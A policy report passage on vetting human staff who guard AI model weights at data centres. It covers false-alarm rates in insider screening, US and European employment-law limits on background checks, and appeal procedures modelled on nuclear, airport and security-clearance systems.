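There seems to be no controlled study of whether continuous vetting catches spies, because spies are too rare and agencies do not publish the cases such a study would need. The best evidence comes from related problems.

A 2005 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders. About 80% of the culprits had behaved in a worrying way at work beforehand. This supports training people to notice such behavior, but the study had no comparison group. If one in ten harmless employees also shouts at a manager or misses work in a given year, most employees who show these signs will be harmless.

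Software has been tested more rigorously. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Ted Senator and colleagues analyzed the computer use of about 5,500 employees at a company. A separate team secretly added records of invented insider attacks. The software ranked daily records of individual users by how suspicious they looked, and the planted attacks were 65 times as common in the top 50 as chance would predict. Such a ranking could save an analyst a great deal of time, but experts wrote the attacks, and a patient spy may behave differently.

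*Cleaning House*, by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015), studied the deterrent effect of software that detects theft by staff at 392 US restaurants. After the software was installed, identifiable theft fell by 22% and revenue rose by 7%. The restaurants adopted it at different times, which helps separate its effect from other trends. A field experiment in call centers by Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) found that some employees cheated more when they believed managers were checking less, while many others did not change their behavior.

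These results probably apply to a technician tempted to sell a disk. They are weaker evidence about someone threatened by a foreign government, or someone who expects to be in another country before anyone looks at the logs. Monitoring can also backfire. In experiments by Chase Thiel and colleagues, people who knew they were being watched broke more rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker when they thought their employer treated them fairly.

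### Thirty false alarms for a quarter of an insider

The earlier estimate of false alarms from the nuclear psychological test assumed that one of the hypothetical site's 600 badge holders would become a hostile insider. One in 2,000 may be more realistic, though nobody knows the true rate. Lyons testified that companies don't report most economic espionage.

At that rate, the site would have 0.3 hostile insiders on average, or one at about every third site of its size. A test with the same error rates as before, catching 80% of them and wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else, would give these results:

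- Hostile insiders flagged: 600 × 1/2,000 × 0.80 = 0.24
- Innocent people flagged: 600 × 1,999/2,000 × 0.05 = 30

A flag makes a person 16 times as likely to be hostile, but this only raises the chance from 0.05% to 0.8%. About 125 innocent people would be flagged for each hostile insider flagged.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made a similar calculation in their 2003 report on the polygraph. They imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the evidence on screening supported. The examiner could set it to catch most spies or to spare most innocent people:

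| Test | Hostile people caught | Hostile people missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per hostile person caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented site, 600 people | 0.24 | 0.06 | 30 | 125 |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies, 10,000 people | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 200 |
| Polygraph set to spare the innocent, 10,000 people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 20 |

With the stricter setting, a failed test is stronger evidence that an employee is a spy, but eight of the ten spies still pass. The Academies concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. Federal law also bars most private employers from using it.

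### What a flag may trigger

When the odds are 125 to 1 that a flagged person is innocent, an operator cannot fairly dismiss someone because of a flag or tell colleagues that the person is under suspicion, but it can check the person again. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, on average 1.5 innocent people and 0.19 hostile insiders would remain flagged. The odds would fall to about 8 to 1, and a reviewer could examine those few files closely.

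Two checks on the same person are rarely fully independent. An engineer going through a divorce may have a worse credit record and a worse temper, so a credit alert and a supervisor's concern may reflect the same event. The second check should use a different kind of evidence. After a credit alert, for example, the reviewer could look at what the engineer has copied and which doors they have opened.

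The odds also depend on what caused the flag. Very few innocent custodians copy model weights to a personal account. If an alarm for such copying wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 and caught 80% of hostile insiders, it would flag an average of 0.06 innocent people and 0.24 hostile ones at the site. The odds would be 4 to 1 that a flagged person was hostile, which justifies locking the account at once and asking questions afterward.

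The first response can therefore vary with the evidence:

| Evidence | First response |
|---|---|
| A score, an unusual pattern or one colleague's concern | The reviewing official checks existing logs and records; access stays the same |
| A confirmed fact with several possible explanations, such as an unreported trip or a large new debt | A private conversation; a second person approves the most sensitive actions in the meantime |
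| Direct evidence of a serious breach, such as copied weights or a disabled log | Immediate suspension of access, and a search of older logs |

The threshold for temporarily limiting a custodian's access needs to be lower, because stolen weights cannot be recovered. At a 5% error rate, a round of testing would wrongly flag about one of the 20. Asking that person to work without the encryption keys for two days, on full pay, does little harm if the operator treats it as routine.

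Flags also accumulate. If the site ran the 5% test every year and its errors were random, about 40% of innocent staff would have at least one flag after 10 years. A later reviewer might mistake an old false alarm for a sign of trouble, so the official who closes a case should record what the flag was, what they checked and why they found no problem.

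## Employment-law limits on private background screening

A government investigator can ask about almost any part of a person's life, but a private operator that asks the same questions, at hiring or later, may break employment and privacy laws. These laws mostly control when the operator may ask, what it has to tell the person and what it may do with the answer. They rarely forbid a check altogether.

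Suppose the invented site is in California, where most leading AI developers have their headquarters, and an administrator from Ohio applies for a job there. The applicant left prison eight years ago after serving a year for fraud, owes $60,000 on credit cards and has a brother who works for a state-owned company in China. They take medication for anxiety and use cannabis on weekends. Many other states have lighter rules, but these laws generally apply based on where a person works, so California's can also cover someone who administers a Texas data center remotely from California.

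### Notice and consent before the check

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies whenever an employer gets a report on someone's character, reputation or finances from an outside screening firm. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* requires the operator to first tell the applicant about the report in a document that contains nothing else, and to get written permission. Medical information in the report requires separate, specific consent.

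Employers often break the "nothing else" rule by accident. In *Gilberg v. California Check Cashing Stores* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had put other states' notices on the same form. A person can recover actual losses for a careless violation. For a willful one, they can recover $100 to $1,000 even without any loss, plus lawyers' fees and possibly punitive damages. If the invented site willfully used a bad form for all 600 badge holders, it could owe up to $600,000 before punitive damages.

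California also has the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). According to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, the federal rules on "investigative" reports cover interviews with people who know the applicant, while ICRAA covers information on character or lifestyle from any source. The operator's notice must name the screening firm and describe the nature and scope of the inquiry. The applicant can tick a box to request a copy of the report, which the operator must send within three business days of receiving the report, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

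The applicant may also inspect the screening firm's file, but California's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* lets the firm keep its interview sources confidential unless the applicant sues. If a former neighbor says something damaging, the firm can report it only if it has tried to confirm the statement with a second source or if the neighbor is the best possible source.

A violation costs the operator the person's actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Courts can add punitive damages for gross negligence. The $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions, but if all 340 people in the site's deep group sued separately, the total would be at least $3.4 million. It could be higher, because courts have not settled whether the minimum applies to each report or to each violation.

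Neither law requires advance notice when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate suspected misconduct. If an alarm shows a custodian copying weights, the operator can bring in investigators without warning the custodian. Routine monitoring is harder because each alert from a commercial court-records service may count as a new report under ICRAA, requiring its own notice and a copy of the report.

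### Criminal history, credit and social media

The California Legislature's *AB1008* (2017) created the Fair Chance Act, which requires an employer with at least five workers to make a conditional job offer before asking about convictions. The employer generally may not consider arrests that never led to a conviction, or convictions that a court has sealed or dismissed. The law also protects current employees whose employer rechecks their background, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Fair Chance Act* fact sheet.

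The operator might never learn of the applicant's fraud conviction, because ICRAA bars screening firms from reporting convictions more than seven years after the case, imprisonment or parole ended. Federal law sets no time limit on reporting convictions. Under the airport rule, a felony fraud conviction from nine years ago would bar the same person from loading baggage. ICRAA's seven-year limit applies only to screening firms, so the operator's own staff could still find the Ohio court record if they knew where to look.

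Local rules can add more steps. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), Los Angeles County's 2024 ordinance covers employers in its unincorporated areas, including those with remote workers there, and regulates the wording of job advertisements.

California allows employers to run credit checks only for certain jobs. The Legislature's *AB 22* (2011) lists them, and they include managers and people with access to trade secrets or other valuable confidential information. Model weights should qualify as a trade secret if the company protects them, so the operator can probably check the administrator's credit, but it must name the legal basis in its notice. Willful violations of the state's credit-reporting law can bring punitive damages of $100 to $5,000 each.

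The site's 40 door guards and its power and cooling engineers could shut down a hall or let a thief into it, but their jobs may involve no confidential information of the kind the law describes, so the operator might have to leave finances out of their "deep" vetting. At least 10 other states and two large cities have passed similar laws, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Tightening Consumer Protections* (2024). The center wants California to narrow its exceptions.

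Anyone may read an applicant's public posts, but California and many other states forbid employers to ask for the password to a personal account. California also forbids requiring an applicant to open a personal account in front of an interviewer. Its law has an exception for investigating misconduct but none for national security, and even in a misconduct investigation the employer can't ask for a password. The law sets no fine of its own, so an applicant would have to sue under general labor law.

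### Health, relatives, polygraphs and cannabis

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), an employer may not ask about disabilities or give a medical examination before making a job offer. After a conditional offer, it may do both if it treats everyone entering that job the same way. It can withdraw the offer because of a disability only for a reason that is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

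This affects the written psychological test that nuclear plants use. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI, a common test that can reveal mental disorders, was a medical examination. The invented site could therefore give it only after a job offer. In California, the examination must also be job-related and necessary for the business, according to Seyfarth Shaw. The operator could not reject the administrator simply for taking medication for anxiety, but it could ask a psychologist whether the condition would affect the administrator's judgment or reliability in that job.

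A court can award back pay for an ADA violation. If the discrimination was intentional, it can also award up to $300,000 in further damages against a company with more than 500 workers. The ADA has no general national-security exception for private employers, but a federal regulation gives employers a defense when another federal law required what they did, which helps protect nuclear plants that give a federally required test.

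Questions about relatives can also violate the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), which bars employers from asking for genetic information, including illnesses in the applicant's family. An interviewer might reasonably want to know whether a foreign government could pressure the applicant through a brother in China, but asking whether the brother needs expensive medical treatment may be illegal. GINA has no exception for national security, and the damages are the same as under the ADA. Interviewers should ask about relatives' employers and government ties, not their health.

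The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie-detector test. The government can fine a violator more than $25,000, and the person tested can sue for lost pay. The act does not cover government employers, and agencies such as the CIA may also test contractors' staff. A private employer may request a test while investigating a specific theft or act of espionage or sabotage, if it reasonably suspects the employee.

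Another exception lets security companies give polygraph tests to applicants for guard jobs if the companies protect proprietary information or facilities important to national security. Federal law might therefore allow a polygraph for a guard at the invented site but not for a custodian who holds the encryption keys. Polygraphs flag so many innocent people that the operator loses little by not using them.

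California also protects cannabis use outside work. Since 2024, employers there generally may not ask about past use or punish someone for a test that finds only inactive traces of cannabis. They can still act on impairment at work and test for other drugs. Slides from the California Civil Rights Department list exceptions for the building trades and for jobs that involve a federal background investigation or security clearance. The law also does not override drug tests that federal law requires, including those for federal licenses. It would therefore protect an ordinary administrator but might not protect an electrician building a new data hall. A wrongly rejected applicant can seek damages under the state's civil-rights law.

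### Notices and individual assessment at the decision

If the applicant had left prison four years ago, the conviction would have appeared in the report. Before rejecting the applicant because of it, the operator would have to give them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights under the FCRA. This gives the applicant a chance to point out that the report describes somebody else. After rejecting the applicant, the operator would have to send a second notice.

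The Fair Chance Act adds an individual assessment of how serious the crime was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. A fraud conviction is obviously relevant to a job that controls accounts and logs, but a drunk-driving conviction probably isn't. The operator then sends a written preliminary decision and waits at least five business days for a reply. Applicants get five more business days if they dispute the report and are collecting evidence. A second letter gives the final decision and explains how to complain to the state.

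An operator would break this rule if it copied the airport's list of 28 crimes and automatically refused everyone convicted of one, but a California airport may use the list because federal law requires it to.

A successful complaint can bring damages with no fixed cap. HRMorning's *Employer Pays $93K Over Revoked Job Offer* reports that a California city paid $93,000 to settle a claim that it had withdrawn an offer without an individual assessment and ignored evidence that the background report was wrong. The assessment costs much less. If 7 of the 68 people the site hires into its deep group each year needed two extra weeks, the delay would leave an average of 0.3 posts vacant.

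### Disparate impact after the federal retreat

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also covers disparate impact, in which a practice excludes one group more than others without intent to discriminate. For example, rejecting everyone with a criminal record would exclude Black applicants more often, and rejecting everyone with relatives in China would mostly exclude people of Chinese origin. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, but may still lose if it refused a less discriminatory alternative that works as well.

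The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give these cases the lowest priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the existing federal guidelines unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the opinion treats background checks as "presumptively job-related". Under its reading, a check would create liability only if it were irrational or arbitrary.

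The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted on October 28 to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records. It also plans to withdraw most of its 1978 guidelines on hiring selection, which explain how to show that a test measures what a job requires. The proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

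None of this repeals Title VII. Rejected applicants and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins pointed out in July 2026, and courts do not have to accept the Justice Department's opinion. In California, applicants must file a charge with the EEOC within 300 days of the refusal, then sue within 90 days of receiving the agency's notice that they may do so. An applicant who wins a federal disparate-impact claim can get back pay and an order to change the practice, but not punitive damages. California's civil-rights law separately bans using conviction history in a way that has an unjustified adverse impact, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Additional Modifications to Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2023).

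The operator should therefore keep a written explanation of why each question matters for each job. Proving that connection will be harder if the EEOC withdraws its 1978 guidelines, which gave employers an accepted way to do it.

Title VII also has a national-security exception. An employer may refuse to employ someone who fails a security requirement that the government imposes under a statute or executive order. The exception covers clearance requirements but not a private company's own security policy.

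### What three kinds of investigator may do

The table compares a private operator in California with a nuclear plant and a government clearance investigation.

| Subject | Private operator, unaided | Nuclear plant operator | Government investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Court records, after a job offer; a screening firm can report convictions for only seven years | Full FBI record, from fingerprints | FBI, state and local records |
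| Credit | Only for listed jobs | Full history, as federal rules require | Yes |
| Social media | Public posts | Public posts | Public posts; government policy also bars asking for passwords |
| Psychological testing | After an offer, if the job justifies it | Required for unescorted access | If the file raises a concern |
| Relatives' illnesses | No | No | Generally no |
| Polygraph | Only for some guards and theft inquiries | Same as other private employers | Yes, at some agencies |
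| Cannabis use outside work | Generally no | Must test for it | May ask, and weighs past use |
| Intelligence files | No | No; the government checks names against the terrorist watch list | Yes |
| Refusing someone before showing them a screening firm's report | No | No | Yes, in some national-security investigations |

Under the FCRA's national-security exception, an agency may withhold a report from the person it covers only if a senior official states in writing why disclosure would cause harm, such as exposing classified information. When the investigation ends, the agency must give the person the report with any classified parts removed. In terrorism inquiries, the U.S. Code also lets the government forbid a credit bureau from revealing that the government asked for the person's file.

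### Lyons's complaint about foreign-influence checks

In Senate testimony in April 2026, Lyons argued that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. He said the law gives candidates a right to see their reports, and that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared".

Suppose an applicant works for Chinese intelligence and the applicant's brother works for one of its front companies. If the applicant saw a report that listed the brother's employer, they would learn what investigators had found. Before applying to the next AI company, the applicant could leave the brother off the form or invent a better explanation.

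But Lyons overstates how much ICRAA restricts screening. The law allows the check if the candidate consents, and it lets a screening firm keep interview sources confidential. It also drops the notice and copy requirements when the employer already suspects misconduct. His complaint therefore applies mainly to new applicants and routine rechecks, not to an employee suspected of copying files.

Companies can avoid much of the problem by running the checks themselves. If the operator's own staff collect the information, the operator must give the applicant copies only of public records, such as convictions and lawsuits, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.53*. That section would not cover an analyst's notes on the brother, but California's general privacy law may. It lets employees and applicants ask larger companies for personal information about them, subject to exceptions.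 In-house checks suit a company like Anthropic, with dozens of counterintelligence staff, but a small data-center operator will probably need an outside firm.

### Government advice or federal preemption

Lyons asks Congress to override ICRAA and give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check their employees for foreign influence. He also wants to make these checks mandatory for every federal contractor and grant recipient, including universities and builders with no connection to AI. Just Security proposes a narrower override that would apply only to state procedural rules, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. As an alternative, it suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

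Even if Congress overrode ICRAA, the FCRA would still require the operator to show applicants a screening firm's report before refusing them because of it. Congress would have to amend the FCRA too to let operators keep these reports secret. If it simply removed the duty to disclose, private companies would have more freedom to withhold reports than federal agencies have.

When California's legislature passed its current rules requiring copies of reports, it explained that victims of identity theft may not know about the crime for years, and that seeing a report can alert them. A 2013 Federal Trade Commission study found that 5% of consumers had credit-report mistakes serious enough to raise the cost of a loan. At that rate, 17 people in the site's deep group could have a serious error in their files. A person who can't see the report can't explain that the $60,000 debt belongs to someone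 with the same name.

Secrecy would also make discrimination harder to prove. A reviewer might treat every relative in China as a serious risk and every relative in France as harmless, and the rejected applicant would know only that the company had changed its mind. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that every screening method should measure what the job requires. The paper is about AI hiring tools, but foreign-influence checks need the same test, and outsiders can't apply it if the applicant's file is secret.

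The government option would protect intelligence sources and give small operators expertise they can't afford, but it has a similar weakness because nobody at the company could tell whether the recommendation was based on good evidence. The federal Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents request government records about themselves, though agencies can withhold classified and some investigative material. Most of the 35 visa holders at the hypothetical site would not have that right.

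An operator that follows government vetting advice could also face a discrimination suit without being able to explain its decision. NSPM-11, the 2026 memorandum that offers vetting help to AI companies, does not require them to use it, so a refusal to hire based on that help probably would not qualify for Title VII's national-security exception.

A better remedy would be to give applicants a summary instead of the full copy, but only for the 100 custodians, administrators and security staff. Applicants would still consent to the check, learn the substance of any concern and have time to answer it. The operator could withhold details that would expose a source or an investigative method. The FCRA already takes a similar approach to misconduct investigations, where the employer gives the person a summary after acting against them. In vetting, the summary should come before the refusal, while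 the applicant can still correct a mistake.

### How a license condition changes the law

Several of these restrictions do not apply when the law requires the check. A facility license could therefore make legal some checks that an operator can't choose to do on its own. The effect depends on the wording of each exception:

| Law | What its exception requires | What a license condition could do |
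|---|---|---|
| Fair Chance Act | A federal, state or local law that requires a criminal check | Remove the state's offer-first and individual-assessment rules |
| California credit law | A law that requires the information in the report | Allow credit checks on door guards and engineers |
| ICRAA's seven-year limit | A regulator's explicit order to check for the older records | Let a screening firm report the old fraud conviction |
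| California cannabis law | A federal background investigation, clearance or drug-testing requirement | Allow testing, if a federal license requires it |
| ADA | Another federal law that requires the step | Help defend a psychological test, if the license is federal |
| Title VII | A security program under a statute or executive order | Possibly cover refusals, if the license belongs to such a program |

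A license condition requiring "appropriate screening" would probably change very little, because the operator would still choose the checks. The regulator has to name the checks and the jobs that require them. Putting these in a regulation would also be safer than putting them in one site's license, since a court might not treat a single license condition as a "law".

A license would not remove ICRAA's notice, consent and copy rules, so Lyons's problem would remain. It would not remove the main FCRA duties either. An operator might argue that a check required by its license falls under the FCRA's exclusion for investigations of "compliance with Federal, State, or local laws and regulations" (text on govinfo). If a court agreed, the operator would not need to give advance notice or get consent, but would still have to provide a summary after a refusal. Asking for consent is much safer, because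 Congress added the exclusion in 2003 mainly to deal with workplace investigations, and it does not cover inquiries into someone's credit.

The exemptions also remove a protection for applicants. Once the law requires a criminal check, an employer can lawfully skip the state's individual assessment, even if the license does not require the employer to reject anyone. A regulator could prevent this by requiring both the check and the assessment.

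Only Congress could extend the FCRA's national-security exception to private employers, allow routine polygraphs for custodians or change the ban on asking about relatives' illnesses. Congress would also have to give an agency authority over data-center vetting before that agency could override state law. California could amend its own ICRAA, but similar laws in other states would still apply. As with nuclear plants, a federal license condition could give operators access to FBI records only if a statute authorized it.

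### Criminal records in the European Union and Britain

Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows an employer to handle conviction data only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards. The rules therefore differ between countries, and an applicant's consent is usually not enough, because a person who needs a job can't freely refuse. Handling the data without a legal basis can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The United Kingdom kept similar rules after leaving the EU, with a maximum of £17.5 million or 4%. A British employer can ask for a basic check, which shows only unspent convictions (those the law does not yet treat as old enough to ignore). More detailed checks are available only for jobs listed in law, which do not normally include data-center technician. British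 law also makes it a crime to force an applicant to request their full police record and hand it over. Government security vetting can look further, but the operator needs a government sponsor, much as in the United States.

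## Refusing or withdrawing access, and the right to appeal

Losing access can end a career. Every nuclear plant learns of a refusal by any other, and a union official quoted in IBEW's *Unescorted Access Changes Threaten to Leave Nuclear Workers at Risk* calls the loss "essentially a career-ender". The IBEW represents electrical workers, including many at nuclear plants. Because vetting officials sometimes get the facts wrong, all three systems give a refused person some way to reply:

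| | Contractor's clearance | Nuclear plant access | Airport badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A written statement of reasons | The grounds for the refusal | Word that the FBI record shows a disqualifying crime |
| Evidence shown | The unclassified evidence | Personal information on file, which the worker may correct | A copy of the FBI record, on request |
| Who hears the appeal | An administrative judge | An independent manager; at some unionized plants, also an arbitrator | The airport, after the police or FBI correct the record |
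| Time | Almost nine months in two recent cases | No limit in the federal rule | 30 days to say that the record is wrong |
| Court review of the merits | Almost never | Possible, in an ordinary lawsuit | Possible, but a fixed list of crimes leaves little to argue about |

### Appealing a clearance decision

The statement of reasons lists the facts that worry the government and the guideline each falls under. A contractor's employee has 20 days to answer and can ask for a hearing before a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). This right dates from *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Supreme Court ruled for an aeronautical engineer who lost his clearance because of statements by people he never got to question.

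When a fact is disputed, the government needs "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance" of evidence for its version, a standard Jones quotes in *DOHA Hearings*. This means it does not have to prove that its version is more likely than not. The employee then has to show why the fact should not matter, for example because they have since paid off a debt.

Jones describes a software engineer who received a statement of reasons in May 2025 and lost the case 266 days later. A government shutdown accounted for 43 of those days. In another case, from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), the applicant won after 258 days, but the government appealed. DOHA publishes no average duration, so these two cases are only a rough guide. Neither period includes the months that the investigation took.

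ClearanceJobs counted 627 published DOHA appeal cases in one year, a quarter fewer than the year before. Money problems came up more often than all other issues combined, and DOHA upheld most of the refusals. The count leaves out people who didn't contest the letter they received, so it can't be used to estimate how often the original decision was wrong.

In June 2026, a problem arose because DCSA, which investigates most applicants, had begun to hold some appeal hearings itself. A 1995 executive order lets a refused person appear before an authority "other than the investigating entity", and a government legal opinion concluded that DCSA's hearings broke this rule. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon stopped the hearings and declared the past decisions void. According to the law firm JAG Defense, DOHA is reviewing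 those cases and can order a new hearing even for someone who won. An AI regulator can avoid this problem by keeping appeals in a separate office from investigations from the start.

### *Egan* and the courts

Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Navy base for nuclear submarines, lost his job when the Navy refused him a clearance because of criminal convictions and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, Blackmun (1988) wrote for the Supreme Court that the board that hears federal employees' dismissal appeals could review whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether Egan was a risk.

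Lower courts have since applied the decision widely. Federal News Network's *1988 Supreme Court case prevents security clearance challenges* describes an intelligence-agency budget analyst who said he lost his clearance because his wife worked for an Islamic organization. In 2013, a federal appeals court refused to hear his claim.

In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argues that officials read too much into the case. The Court was deciding what Congress had intended when it set up the dismissal board, and its remarks about presidential power went beyond that question. The Court also left Congress free to provide for review, so a data-center law could expressly allow judges to examine why an agency refused a weight custodian.

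Judges have also set limits themselves. Four months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* that a CIA employee dismissed after disclosing his homosexuality could bring constitutional claims. In 2012, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that employees can sue their agency if colleagues, acting out of bias, knowingly gave its security officials false information. But according to Goldberg's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, that court has never taken up a constitutional challenge to a clearance decision itself, though Goldberg sees signs that some of its judges may be ready to.

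### Nuclear plants and the *Exelon* decision

A nuclear worker who is refused access has fewer stages of appeal. Under 10 CFR 73.56, the operator must tell the worker the grounds, accept further information and provide an "impartial and independent internal management review". The worker has no access in the meantime. People in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own clearance program, by contrast, can take a refusal to a hearing examiner, and a review panel then considers the case.

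Unions wanted someone outside the company to have a say in decisions about access. Exelon, which ran plants in three states, dismissed two workers and withdrew their access because it believed they had lied about drug or alcohol abuse. Under their union's contract, disputes over "working conditions" went to a private arbitrator, and Exelon asked a court to rule that no arbitrator could restore access.

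Exelon lost on appeal in 2012. The opinion, reproduced in Go Syfert's *Exelon Generation Co. v. Local 15, Int'l Bhd. of Elec. Workers* (2012), centers on a small change in wording. The 1991 rule said that the review procedure "may be" an internal one, and the 2009 version said that it "must provide for" one. Exelon read the new wording as ruling out every other kind of review, but the judges read it as a minimum that a company could exceed. They also noted that the NRC had allowed arbitration in 1991 and had never announced a change in that position. In 1991 the agency had also said that a wrongly refused worker could sue in state or federal court.

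In a separate opinion in *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers*, Posner (2012), another judge of that court, accepted the ruling but called the absence of government review "both strange and dangerous". He worried that arbitrators tend to compromise because they need both sides to keep hiring them. A typical award gives the worker the job back with a last warning and no back pay. That may be sensible in a dispute over lateness, but access to a reactor can only be granted or denied. He added that employers at plants without a union had "carte blanche" to withdraw access.

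The argument lasted seven years. The industry's trade association asked the NRC in 2013 to bar outsiders from overturning refusals, and in 2016 the agency's staff still maintained that the court had misread the rules, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016). In August 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to end the rulemaking. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third-Party Reviews of Access Authorization, Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019) reports that the dissenter, Annie Caputo, objected to keeping a "muddled status quo". An operator that obeys an arbitrator could break another NRC rule, and would then have to hope that the agency chose not to enforce it. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would leave the review procedure unchanged.

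Nobody seems to publish how often arbitrators restore access. IBEW Local 1289, which represented 230 workers at the Oyster Creek plant, told the NRC in 2016 that it had several times won back the jobs of people whom Exelon had falsely accused, and that the company rarely gave a full explanation. After the 2012 ruling, Exelon Generation had asked the NRC whether its criteria for granting access were protected security information, in which case workers might have to argue that they met criteria they could not read.

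Arbitration would help few people at the hypothetical site unless its staff belonged to a union whose contract allowed arbitration of access decisions. A regulator that wants staff to be able to appeal to an outside body therefore has to create that process.

### Airport badges and port cards

If an FBI record appears to disqualify an airport worker, the airport must tell the worker before it refuses the badge. The worker then has 30 days to tell the airport that the record is wrong, and must get the police or the FBI to correct it. This process helps a worker whose record wrongly includes a robbery by someone with the same name, but not one who committed a robbery nine years ago and has done nothing wrong since.

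Port workers and truck drivers who carry hazardous materials have a better procedure, set out in part 1515 of TSA's regulations. They can appeal by arguing that TSA has the facts wrong, or accept the facts and ask for a waiver on the grounds that they are no longer a danger. In deciding on a waiver, TSA considers what the person did, how long ago and what has happened since, but it won't grant waivers for a few crimes, such as espionage.

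According to the National Security Law Firm, workers can ask an administrative law judge to review a denied waiver, or a denied appeal if TSA refused them because of intelligence or suspected terrorism. The firm charges $2,495 for the first stage alone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), workers can challenge TSA's final finding that they are a threat in a federal appeals court. The scope section of part 1515 names air-cargo workers but not ordinary airport badge holders, and it limits waivers to port workers and drivers. TSA does not seem to publish regular figures on how many people win.

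An operator that adopts a fixed list of disqualifying crimes should also allow waivers. Otherwise, it will have to turn away a good technician over an old fraud conviction that no longer worries anyone, or quietly ignore its own list.

### When the operator is the judge

An operator has reasons to let the wrong people stay. Suppose one of the invented site's 20 custodians copies a file to a personal account. Reporting it could alarm customers and investors, and dismissing the custodian could leave a crew without a spare, so the manager may decide it was an honest mistake. Posner found this side of the problem especially disturbing, because an unreliable employee at a nuclear plant could do catastrophic damage. Mistaken approvals are also harder to notice than mistaken refusals, because the person approved has no reason to complain.

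The operator can also misuse vetting to punish staff. If an administrator tells a regulator that the company has switched off its logs, a manager can call the administrator unreliable and withdraw their access. Jim Hunter, then head of the IBEW's utility department, warned that a plant manager who disliked "the way an employee is looking at him" could drive that employee out of the industry.

The reviewing official should report to someone other than the managers who need the shift filled, because a manager's own conduct may be in question. Operators can fairly reply that they know the work and the person better than any outsider, and that a spy in the server hall would hurt them most, but neither point solves that problem. If an investigator recommends refusal and the official grants access anyway, the file should go to the regulator automatically.

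A separate rule should ban retaliation. Federal law protects nuclear workers who raise safety concerns, and they have 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. A simple precaution before any suspension is to ask whether the person has made a complaint in the past year and whether anyone named in it prompted the suspension request. If so, someone else should make the decision. The complaint should not block the suspension, because a real spy could file one for protection.

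An outside appeal panel would have a small caseload. If 2% of the 68 people the site hires into its deep group each year failed vetting, and 1% of its 600 badge holders lost access, the site would produce about seven cases a year. Deciding what the panel may order is harder. It could award pay, clear the person's record and send the case back to a new official, but leave the final grant of access to the operator, so that a company is not forced to hand its encryption keys to someone it distrusts. The operator could then refuse again, so a second refusal should need the regulator's agreement.

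### When the government is the judge

In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance the day before it would have expired. Oppenheimer had led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. In 2022, the government found that the process had been unfair and annulled the decision, 55 years after his death.

In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, whom he had dismissed as head of the federal cybersecurity agency in 2020 after Krebs called that year's election secure. In the same memorandum, he suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, pending a review. The memorandum contained no accusations against those employees. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and security experts called these actions retaliation in an open letter.

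SentinelOne said fewer than 10 of its employees had clearances and it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned within a week, saying he wanted to fight the matter on his own. Neither the government nor the company appears to have announced how the review ended.

A similar memorandum would have a very different effect at a data center whose license required clearances. If all 340 people in the invented site's deep group needed clearances, the memorandum could leave nobody to work in the server halls unescorted. The company would then have a strong reason to give the government whatever it wanted, including on matters unrelated to security.

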